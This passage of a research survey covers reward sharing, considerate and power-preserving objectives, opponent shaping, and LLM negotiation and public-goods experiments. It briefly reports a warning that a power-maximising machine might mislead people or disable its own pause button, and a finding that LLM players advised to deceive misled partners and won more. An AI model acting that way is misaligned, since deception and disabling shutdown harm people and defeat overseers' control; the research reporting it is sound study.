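A's algorithm can change only x, and raising x lowers V_A whatever B does, so x falls to 0. The same happens to y, and both agents end up with 2. In a repeated game they could discover that cooperating leads the other agent to cooperate in return, but Lee, Wang and colleagues note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) that naive learners often settle on mutual defection there too.

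Adding B's payoff, weighted by α, to A's reward reverses the direction of learning once α exceeds one half, the threshold found earlier for this game.

Researchers have tried several designs of this kind, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) review. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer gave agents a prosocial reward that rose with the group's average payoff, which helped the agents find the better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. Edward Hughes and colleagues used inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning less than the others. This helps when agents can punish one another, because an agent that earns less than a cheat then has a reason to punish it. Kevin McKee and colleagues varied agents' social value orientation, a psychological measure of how someone weighs their own payoff against other people's. They found some evidence that groups with mixed orientations reach more equal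 payoffs.

### Sharing rewards by contract

A self-interested agent has no reason to adopt such designs, so Willis and colleagues propose the contracts mentioned at the start, which they call reward exchange. Every agent agrees to keep a share s of its future reward and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i then receives

R′_i = s·R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j.

The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4s + (1 − s), or 1 + 3s, by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4 − 3s by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when s is below 2/3, so s\* is 2/3. An agent that keeps two thirds of its own reward and receives one third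 of its partner's counts the partner's payoff half as much as its own, which matches the earlier threshold of one half. With n agents, the weight on each of the others is (1 − s)/[(n − 1)s].

The contract transfers real reward, however, so when A gives B a share of its income, B is the one that gains a stake in A's success. A could therefore try this alone. In the dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If A signs away slightly more than a third of its reward, B does better by cooperating, even if A keeps defecting. A then earns 4 and keeps about 2.67, and both agents do better than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A would have to sign away half its reward to win B's cooperation, and would keep 2, the same as from mutual defection. A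 one-sided gift therefore benefits A only if, before the transfer, B's cooperation adds much more to A's reward than it takes from B's.

In larger groups, players can keep more of their rewards by choosing who receives their transfers. Willis and colleagues describe three players who each gain 1 by defecting. In one version, cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other players. In another, the players stand in a circle and cooperating gives 3 to the next player. The self-interest level is 3/5 in both versions, but in the circle each player can keep 3/4 of its reward if it gives the rest to the player whose cooperation benefits it.

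Signing the contract can be a dilemma too. Suppose two of the players in the first version sign and the third stays out. The two signatories cooperate and get 1.5 each, more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected. The outsider gets 4, more than the 3 it would get by joining. A contract that takes effect only if all three sign removes the incentive to stay out, provided the outsider believes that the other two would refuse to go ahead without it.

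### How much sharing simulated dilemmas need

s\* is easy to calculate when agents choose between two actions, but much harder when they move around an environment, see only part of it and can cooperate to any degree. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated s\* in such environments by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning.

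In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow faster when more are left in the patch, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms that benefit the eater, the whole group or everyone except the eater.

The researchers tested how much sharing it takes to make agents cooperate after they have learned to be selfish. They first trained each agent alone, then added the others one at a time, with every agent learning from its own rewards. Next they lowered s in steps, from about three quarters down to an equal split, training for 18 million time steps at each value. They ran this with five random seeds and took s\* to be the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. Each agent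 had its own neural network, but all trained together under the same contract.

| | Estimated s\* | Equivalent weight on each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Commons Harvest** | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| **Clean Up** | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| **Externality Mushrooms** | not a dilemma | none needed |

The agents in the first two games have to give away about 70 per cent of their rewards, but each of the six other agents receives about 12 per cent. An agent therefore needs no more concern for any one of them than it would in the two-player dilemma.

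In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents looked after the apples, while groups of five or more stripped the patches. The picker gets the whole benefit of an extra apple but bears a smaller share of the damage as the group grows. With seven agents, the average total was 295 apples at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. Even 540 was less than one agent could harvest alone, so all seven would have been better off if one had done all the harvesting and the apples had been split equally.

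The total in Clean Up rose from 3,646 at s = 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25. The game's estimated self-interest level depends on the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same self-interest level as Commons Harvest.

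In a recorded game of Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples and received only a share of those the others picked. At s = 0.25, an agent in this position would receive an eighth of the harvest, only slightly less than an equal seventh. Cleaning therefore benefits the agent by its original objective, which would not be true if the agent had merely learned to value the others' apples.

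In Externality Mushrooms, eating green mushrooms is the better choice even for an egoist, although the immediate rewards resemble a dilemma. A red mushroom gives its eater 1, while a green one gives each of the five agents only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when the others eat them too. Agents that trained together from the start didn't learn this and ate mostly red. Those that began alone and were gradually introduced to the others did learn it. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. The first group behaved selfishly because it had failed to learn what was in its own interest, and respect for others does not correct that failure.

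Willis and colleagues also mixed cooperative and selfish agents after training, with their policies fixed. In Commons Harvest, an agent always earned more with the selfish policy, no matter how many others cooperated, so a lone respectful agent earns less by holding back. In Clean Up, a single cooperator can do little for the group, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. These tests did not let the selfish agents learn from the cooperator or let the cooperator offer them a contract.

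Mixing rewards does not work in every game. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, compared several methods, including D3C, in which agents learn how far to mix their rewards. D3C did well in the Coin Game and in a game about clearing snow. In a hunting game, an agent that hunted early left the map and missed its share of later kills, so D3C agents waited until the last few steps and often failed to catch a stag together. D3C did worse than independent learning in a twelve-agent foraging game where some agents could pick forbidden berries that permanently reduced the value of everyone else's berries.

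Tang and colleagues' own method uses punishment. An agent first learns which of its neighbours' actions hurt it most, then pays to fine them in proportion to the harm, and fines less often if the fines are not working. In a public goods game, for example, five players can each contribute 1 to a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6, so it loses 0.4. Either approach can make contributing worthwhile: the other four players can each fine a non-contributor more than 0.1, or the player can give the others' payoffs more than one sixth of the weight it gives its own, since its contribution gives them 2.4 in total.

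When punishing agents trained together, they cooperated fully in this game if the fine was at least 0.3. Tang and colleagues also tested a single punishing agent against a partner programmed always to defect. The agent fined the defector often at first and then less and less, which saved it the cost of fines that could not make the defector cooperate.

### Counting gains in proportion

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of payoffs does not mind if one agent does all the work and another gets all the reward, provided the sum is high. To make cooperation fairer, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace each payoff with its logarithm. With two agents, agent 1 maximises

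log u₁ + α·log u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs, which must be positive. Logarithms measure changes in proportion, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 2 to 4. If α is 1, both agents maximise the product of their payoffs, which is Nash's bargaining rule with a fallback of 0 for each.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator is willing to cooperate if (1 + α)·log R is at least log T + α·log S. Here T, R and S stand for the temptation, the reward and the sucker's payoff. This gives a threshold of

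α = log(T/R) / log(R/S).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is about 0.26, roughly half the threshold for a weighted sum. Defection raises the defector's payoff by a third but cuts its partner's by two thirds, and the logarithm gives that loss more weight relative to the gain.

However, the lower threshold doesn't rule out mutual defection. Against a defector, an agent gets log 1 + α·log 4 by cooperating and (1 + α)·log 2 by defecting, so it cooperates only if α is at least 1. When α is between 0.26 and 1, each agent wants to do whatever the other does, as in the Stag Hunt, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. By contrast, at the self-interest level of Willis and colleagues, defection is no longer attractive at all.

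This could be an advantage for an agent that may meet egoists. If it uses a weighted sum with α above one half, it cooperates with everyone, so it gets a payoff of 1 against an egoist. If it uses logarithms with α at one half, it cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate and defects against those it expects to defect, so it gets 2 against a known egoist and 3 with another agent of its own kind, if they trust each other.

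The threshold also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. We got the payoffs in the table by subtracting 1 from the two charitable funds' original payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 2. This makes no difference to an egoist or an agent that uses a weighted sum, but it lowers the threshold from 0.32 to 0.26 for an agent that uses logarithms. Adding 10 to every payoff in the table would raise that threshold to 0.44. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as zero before the agents can be fair in this sense.

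Xu and colleagues tested the idea in Clean Up with seven agents, each with its own network. They first compared two groups whose members gave everyone's results equal weight. The group that used logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and its members picked similar numbers. The group that maximised the plain sum levelled off at about 40, and only two of its members learned to harvest. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (equal) to 1, was close to 0.8.

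Logarithms may not fully explain this. Xu and colleagues trained for only 300,000 time steps, with episodes of 100 steps. Willis and colleagues used 18 million steps for every value of s and found that an equal split of rewards also led to cooperation in Clean Up. The plain sum may be harder to learn from, because most of the reward an agent receives has nothing to do with what it has just done. The new objective reduces this problem by dividing each agent's gains by the amount that agent can already expect.

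Even with logarithms, partial respect worked better than full respect. With the more stable of their two learning algorithms, Xu and colleagues got the largest harvest at α = 0.7. The group with α = 1 did worst on both harvest and equality. Harvests also fell when α was as low as 0.2, because the agents put less effort into cleaning. The other algorithm did best at α = 0.5, but its results were very noisy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples were plentiful enough for seven agents, so the experiment did little to test fairness. All the agents trained together with the same α, and none met a selfish partner.

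### Considerate agents and the harm they leave behind

The agents in these games share a dilemma from start to finish. Often, though, one agent does its job and leaves, and others must live with the state in which it left things. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed "considerate" agents for this situation. Such an agent learns from its own reward, r₁, multiplied by a caring coefficient α₁. When it finishes in some state s′, it also receives

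γ·α₂·F(s′),

where α₂ is its caring coefficient for the others, γ is a discount for the future and F measures how well the others can expect to do from s′ onwards. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want. It therefore works with a set of possible value functions, V, each of which gives the future reward that someone could expect from any state, and with a probability P(V) for each.

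| Version | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| **Expected** | Σ P(V)·V(s′) |
| **Worst case** | the lowest V(s′) among all V that have a positive probability |
| **Losses only** | Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |

The last version is the soft limit described at the start, where s₀ is the state in which the agent found the world. In one example, several agents enter a room by different doors to play with a doll, and the first to arrive decides where to leave it. With the expected version, the first agent leaves the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the longest walk for any of the others is as short as possible. With the losses-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make one of the others walk further.

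The main experiments take place in Craft-World, the simulated workshop. Two agents each have to build a box, and both need the only key to the factory. In one experiment they work at the same time, and the first agent learns while the second follows a fixed routine. Each loses 1 per step, and the second loses a further 100 if it never gets the key.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
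|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/90** | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| **From 1/90 to 1** | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| **Above 1** | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so even a tiny weight on the second agent's outcome is enough to make it return the key. A weight above 1 only shifts a loss of 8 from the second agent to the first. In another experiment, the second agent arrives after the first has gone. As α₂ rises, the first agent starts returning the key, and at higher values it carries extra wood to the factory, even though the second agent could have fetched that wood itself at the same loss or less.

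Respect never benefits the first agent in these experiments, as measured by its original objective: its reward falls from −24 to −25 and then to −33. A gain was hardly possible, because the second agent either follows a fixed routine or arrives too late to return the favour. The results therefore show how much reward the first agent loses through respect, but not how much it might gain. The loss can be very small. If the second agent could give back just over a ninetieth of what it gained from having the key, the first agent would end up better off.

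Caring a great deal about one party can also hurt another. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe three agents heading for an exit, with a garden on the shortest path. The garden's owner loses 20 if anyone walks through it. If the first agent gives the owner's losses the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. If it gives them ten times the weight, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way round too.

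A more general flaw is that the agent can offset harms with benefits. For example, if it thinks two neighbours are equally likely to come next, it can accept an action that leaves one with 4 instead of 10 because the action leaves the other with 20 instead of 10.

| How the agent counts | If it does nothing | If it acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | 10 | 12 |
| **Worst case** | 10 | 4 |
| **Losses only, one value function per neighbour** | 10 | 7 |
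| **Losses only, one value function for their average** | 10 | 10 |

The expected version favours the action, although it ruins the first neighbour. The losses-only version rules it out, unless the designer has combined the two neighbours into a single value function, where the harm no longer shows up. Even with separate value functions, the agent can still harm someone and offset the harm by benefiting the same person. It might break your ladder and leave you timber of equal value, whether or not you would have agreed to the exchange.

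The considerate reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because an agent that expects to leave others worse off can postpone the penalty by carrying on. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this does not happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, the agent does not discount the future, and it is always able to finish. They leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from.

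### Preserving others' power to act

An agent that does not know what others want could try to keep their options open. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the considerate reward that depends on how many tasks the others could still start. A robot cook in a shared kitchen would leave some milk in the fridge because somebody may need it, without having to work out who or why. The caring coefficient sets how much the robot will give up to keep a task possible. The paper reports no new experiments with this version.

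Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and make other people's power the machine's whole objective. They measure a person's power, in bits, as

W = log₂ Σ p_g²,

where p_g is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, and the sum covers every goal they might have. (The exponent can be any number above 1, and 2 is the one they use.) Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a power of 0, because the measure favours choices that reliably work.

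To add up power across people, the machine gives each person a score of −1/2^W. This protects people who have little power. Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers their score from −0.5 to −1. A person who already has such a choice scores at least −0.5, and extra power can never raise that to 0, so their gain can't make up for the loss. This limits the offsetting that spoils the expected version of the considerate reward.

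Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid with one robot and one human, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also warn that such a machine might mislead people about one another's intentions if that helped those people reach their goals, or disable its own pause button if it judged itself useful enough. The robot had no goal of its own, so the experiment could not test whether respecting others' objectives helps an agent achieve its own.

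A machine that increases one person's power can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a user in a grid with walls and movable boxes, while a bystander pursued its own goals. They measured the bystander's power by how much its next three actions influenced where things ended up, and compared this with its power when the assistant acted at random. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's power, measured the same way, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost power across 100 random layouts.

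| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's power | Helps with the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Push adjacent boxes** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push and pull adjacent boxes** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. Some occupied its goal, and others left it shut in a corner because letting it out did not help the user. The assistants that worked towards an inferred goal froze the bystander whenever it came near, probably because its movements made the user's progress harder to predict. The power-maximising assistants had already allowed for a bystander that moved at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

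Yang and colleagues then gave the bystander's power the same weight as the user's. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's power in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The bystander always took the shortest path to its goal, so, like the other party in Craft-World, it could not respond. A real bystander might obstruct an assistant that kept getting in its way, in which case the user could benefit from the assistant's restraint.

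### Steering how others learn

An agent whose partners learn can also influence what they learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The agent keeps its original objective and gives its partner's objective no weight, but takes it into account because it determines how the partner will change. In LOLA, one of the two learning methods in the tests of normative disagreement, agent A chooses its policy θ_A to maximise

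V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η·∂V_B/∂θ_B).

The second term in the brackets is B's policy after its next learning step, where η is the step size. An independent learner would use B's present policy, θ_B, instead.

Shaping achieves nothing in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because learning pushes B towards defection whatever A does. In a repeated game, A can make its moves depend on B's. Suppose A cooperates with probability p if B cooperated in the last round and never cooperates if B defected. Over many rounds, B averages 1 + 2p by always cooperating and 2 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate if p is above one half. A then averages 4 − p. With p at 1, A is playing tit for tat and both get 3. With p at 0.6, A gets 3.4 and B gets 2.2, so A can keep most of the gains while B still does better by cooperating than by defecting.

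A respectful learner is easier to exploit in this way than a selfish one. If B gives A's payoff a weight of one half, B cooperates for any p above 0. A can then cooperate in only one round in ten, which gives A 3.9 and leaves B with 1.2, measured by B's original objective. An egoist in B's place would defect and get 2.

When two agents try to exploit each other, the outcome depends on whether they are still learning. If two agents with p fixed at 0.6 meet, each cooperates less often than the other did in the previous round, and cooperation dies out. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a different result for agents that keep adapting. The researchers first trained an agent against a varied set of simple strategies, so it learned to identify what kind of partner it had and adjust during play. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against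 it, and the second learned to extort the first. When they trained two such extortionists against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating.

An agent that could only adapt was therefore exploited, but two agents that could each exploit the other's adaptability learned to cooperate, without either needing any concern for the other. This depended on their training together. The frozen agent could adjust during play but could no longer learn to resist, and an agent that meets a shaper after its training has ended may be exploited in the same way.

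A newer method, Advantage Alignment, shows how close shaping can come to respect. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would get on average in the same situation. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), which builds on a proof by Duque and colleagues, an agent can shape others by replacing its own advantage, A₁, with

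A₁ + βγ·H·A₂,

where A₂ is the advantage of the same joint action for the other agent, β sets the strength of the effect and γ is the discount for the future. H is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting for less. With more than two agents, the formula has one such term for each of the others.

The product βγH acts as the weight α, but it changes with experience. The agent favours actions that help the other agent when its own results have been better than expected, and actions that hurt the other when they have been worse. It switches between respect and spite purely to serve its original objective. An agent with a fixed weight cannot switch, so it keeps helping a partner that exploits it.

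LOLA needs access to its opponent's policy, payoffs or learning method, which a rival would seldom provide. Lee and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need this information after training. They trained a neural network to act as a learning rule that changes the agent's policy after each match, using the agent's own payoffs and the other player's observed actions. They trained it against copies of the agent, independent learners, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained specifically to exploit the rule. In a tournament of five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the method had the highest average score of all the entrants, and also the highest when entrants played against themselves.

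The tournament tests the agent against partners it did not train with, which hardly any of the work on built-in respect does. But Lee and colleagues did not rely on self-interest alone to produce cooperation between copies. When the agent trained against a copy of itself, they scored each copy by the average of both payoffs, which amounts to a weight of 1 on the other's payoff. Against everyone else, the agent learned only from its own payoff. The winning design combined full respect for copies of itself with shaping of other agents. Researchers could also try this combination with language models, since *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) already reports training them to shape one another.

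## What language-model agents do when objectives conflict

A language model usually negotiates without having been trained to. Researchers describe the situation and the model's objective in a prompt, and the model draws on what it learned from text and from later training as a helpful assistant. This makes its concessions hard to interpret. The model may be following an instruction to be fair, respecting the other side's objective by inferring it and giving it some weight, or agreeing out of habit regardless of what the other side wants.

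Experiments can distinguish between three reasons a model might concede, though most vary only its instructions. If the model concedes because of an instruction, a different instruction should change its behaviour. If it concedes because it respects the other side's objective, its behaviour should change when that objective changes. If it concedes out of habit, it will go on conceding even when that helps nobody.

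### Instructions to be fair

An early test used GPT-4, which many models have since surpassed. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six copies of the model negotiate over a project such as an airport. The parties had to settle five issues, which allowed 720 possible deals, and each party had its own secret scores. A deal had to meet the minimum demands of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder, and about 55 deals did. The researchers ran each version of the game about 20 times.

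When the prompts told all six parties to compromise, 81 per cent of the negotiations ended in a valid deal. Making one party greedy lowered this to 57 per cent, or to 27 per cent if the greedy party was the proposer, who makes the final offer. In another version, one party was a saboteur that preferred no deal. When the saboteur's prompt named a party to isolate, the other five still reached a deal in 58 per cent of runs, but the targeted party got a lower score.

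Greed might still have benefited the greedy party. When a negotiation failed, each party got its minimum acceptable score. The greedy proposer reached a deal a third as often, so it benefited only if each deal gave it more than three times as much above that minimum as it got without being greedy. For a greedy party in another role, the threshold was only 1.4 times. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that final deals could over-reward such a party at the others' expense.

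One comparison in this experiment tested the effect of inferring the other parties' objectives. No party could see another's scores, so even one willing to compromise had to guess what the others wanted. When the prompt told GPT-4 to infer the others' preferences, 81 per cent of negotiations succeeded, compared with 60 per cent without that step. Both versions told the parties to compromise, so the difference came from attention to what the others wanted rather than from greater willingness to compromise. However, the difference amounts to only about four games in 20.

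Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, ran a much larger test with Gemma3-12B, a small open model. One copy bargained for all the autonomous vehicles on a road and another for all the human-driven ones. In each of up to five rounds, both claimed a share of the road, and they reached a deal when their claims added up to no more than the whole. Each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10 per cent. If the talks failed, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic, but the delay reduced the value of that share to 66 per cent. The researchers ran 1,080 negotiations, 270 for each pairing of instructions.

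| Instructions | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| **Both sides aggressive** | 31% |
| **Only the human-driven side fair** | 63% |
| **Only the autonomous side fair** | 85% |
| **Both sides fair** | 99.6% |

A single fair side at least doubled the rate of agreement. Zhou and colleagues do not report the road shares for each pairing, so we cannot tell who gained in the mixed cases. But we can work out how much a fair side could concede without ending up worse off. Suppose traffic is equal on both sides, so a failed negotiation is worth 0.33 to each, and every deal comes in the first round. If two aggressive sides split the road evenly whenever they agree, each averages 0.38.

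An autonomous side that switches to fairness does better as long as its deals give it more than 0.39 of the road, and the threshold for the human-driven side is 0.41. Either side could therefore give up about a fifth of an equal share and still break even, because it would reach many more deals. If the autonomous side settled for 0.39 each time, its average would stay at 0.38, while its aggressive rival's would rise from 0.38 to 0.57.

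The difference between the two mixed cases may come from the prompts, which allowed the aggressive autonomous side to harm human drivers but allowed the aggressive human-driven side only to reduce the other's share. Half the negotiators also received facts about traffic, including that human drivers need larger gaps between vehicles. With these facts, agreement between a fair human-driven side and an aggressive autonomous side fell from 70 to 55 per cent. Perhaps the fair side concluded from the facts that it deserved more and held out for its own standard of fairness, as Stastny and colleagues' learning agents did.

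Agents instructed to be fair sometimes still negotiated aggressively. In one negotiation where both sides had this instruction, the autonomous side wrote in its private notes that it needed "to start aggressively", and it claimed 0.70 of the road while aiming for 0.65. It lowered its claim to 0.65 in the third round, and the two sides agreed.

Polite messages were also a poor guide to concessions. When an agent dismissed its rival's position in private but acknowledged it in public, its public claim was the same as its private target about half the time and lower 40 per cent of the time. The agents' claims distinguished success from failure better than how they talked. After a demand to give way, the other side lowered its claim 52 per cent of the time in negotiations that succeeded and 24 per cent of the time in those that failed.

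Concessions alone did not secure a deal either. In one negotiation between two aggressive sides, the autonomous side lowered its claim from 0.85 to 0.65 over five rounds, while the human-driven side raised its claim from 0.30 to 0.50. The two claims therefore totaled 1.15 in every round, and the talks failed.

### Whether ready agreement wins games

Agreement was the aim in the traffic negotiations, but in a longer contest an agent may lose by agreeing too readily. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, tested this in a game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and send troops to support one another.

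O'Neill and colleagues wanted a long game because shorter tests give alliances little time to form and change. Their examples of shorter tests include the mixed-motive scenarios that Smith and colleagues ran on the Concordia platform in 2025.

Forty people from a university played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then had models play from the same starting positions. The pool of six models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. In further games from 162 starting positions, the researchers added a sentence or two of advice to one player's prompt. In the table, "support" means promises to send troops.

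| Player | Games won | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Deals accepted without a counteroffer | Support promised per deal | Support received per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 41.5% | 73.5% | 56.3% | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| **Average of the six models** | 22.0% | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 44.6% | 96.0% | 79.8% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| **Models, 162 positions** | 22.2% | 93.9% | 68.5% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
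| **With advice to ask for more** | 30.9% | 95.1% | 51.5% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| **With advice to seek support** | 30.9% | 90.0% | 55.2% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| **With advice to deceive** | 32.7% | 93.8% | 60.6% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Humans closed fewer negotiations than the average model but won almost twice as often. The paper puts the human closing rate at 73.5 per cent, or 83.5 in one passage, and both figures are well below the models' rate. But Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as the humans, even though it closed the most negotiations, accepted the most offers unchanged and promised about twice as much support as it received. Readiness to agree therefore doesn't explain who won. Gemini may have played the rest of the game better.

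The test with advice is fairer because the models stayed the same. A player that asked for more won 30.9 per cent of its games instead of 22.2, and it still closed 95 per cent of its negotiations because its opponents agreed to almost anything. An agent can therefore demand more at little risk when its partners are agreeable. Agreement remained valuable, since a player that could not negotiate won only 12.3 per cent of its games.

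Deception raised the win rate about as much as hard bargaining did. Players advised to deceive misled their partners in 83 per cent of negotiations, up from 21 per cent. Players advised to stick to one partner kept 77 per cent of their promises, up from 71 per cent, but won only 16.7 per cent of their games, a drop that could be due to chance.

These gains may not hold if every player follows the same advice, because the researchers changed only one player at a time. None of the five variants' differences from the shared baseline would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. More fundamentally, only one player can win, so nobody can fully respect a rival's objective without giving up its own. The game therefore tests temporary cooperation between rivals, who have good reason to make deals but little reason to care how their partners end up.

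### Cooperation as a habit

O'Neill and colleagues could not tell whether their models agreed so readily because agreeing was to their advantage or because they usually agree. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with a game in which contributing is sometimes useless. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

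An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff at risk p is (1 − p) × 40, which is 36 at a risk of 10 per cent and 4 at a risk of 90 per cent. The group should therefore reach the target when the risk is above one half and contribute nothing when it is below. At zero risk, contributing lowers a player's own payoff and helps nobody, so concern for the others cannot justify it.

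The experiment consisted of 3,950 games, ten for each condition. It tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna and two lighter models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. When six copies of the same model played together, every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. At zero risk, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. Claude, Gemini and Qwen still contributed between 18 and 21 units, and Grok contributed 37.

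Gemini contributed its exact share almost every time and kept an average of 20 units across the eleven risk levels tested. Players who never contributed would also have averaged 20, because they would have kept less than Gemini at high risk and more at low risk. Grok averaged 5, because it kept contributing after the pool had reached its target. Players who contributed their share only when the risk was high enough to justify it would have averaged 25.5.

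The original prompt may have encouraged this behaviour. It specified that the group "must" reach the target, but not what each player's own goal was. With more neutral wording, most models still contributed at zero risk. When the prompt also specified that only a player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing almost entirely at zero risk, but still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent. Grok hardly changed. Instructions could therefore reduce contributions at zero risk without making most models respond to the size of the risk.

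When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but they then contributed the same amounts as before. Ignorance of the better strategy therefore doesn't explain the habit either.

The models responded to their partners, but seldom in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five programs that followed a fixed rule. When the programs never contributed, the target was out of reach, so the model would have done best by keeping everything. Claude gave away 8 units on average, Gemini 14, and Qwen and Grok about 30. In 1,000 games with fixed-rule programs, the models played perfectly in 186, and in all of these an equal share happened to be the best choice.

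Generosity mostly benefited the other players. Two players in the same group face the same risk, so whichever contributes less always has the higher expected payoff unless catastrophe is certain to follow a missed target. In games that mixed two models, every other model earned more than Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when the other five players were copies of Grok, and kept 29.5 when the group reached the target.

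Exact fairness also had a weakness, because it left no margin for a partner's failure. Six copies of Gemini reached the target exactly in every game. When a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round and left the pool 2 units short. Groups of Claude or Grok contributed more than they needed to, so they could absorb such a shortfall. Contributing extra can therefore protect the whole group, including the agent that does so, against one unreliable partner.

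Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens if people copy whichever model earns most. In a population of six agents, this process favoured Qwen, which contributed least, and groups failed more often. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, it favoured Gemini when the risk was 50 or 90 per cent. An agent in a larger population competes with many agents outside its group, so it gains less from doing better than its partners.

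*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) argues that such habits begin when a model learns to predict text and has nothing at stake in the outcome. People often attribute them to the later training that makes models helpful. The paper cites work by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who found that Llama-3-8B had a stronger cooperative tendency before it learned to follow instructions than afterwards. This evidence comes from one model and one game, but if the finding holds more widely, making assistants less eager to please won't remove the habit.

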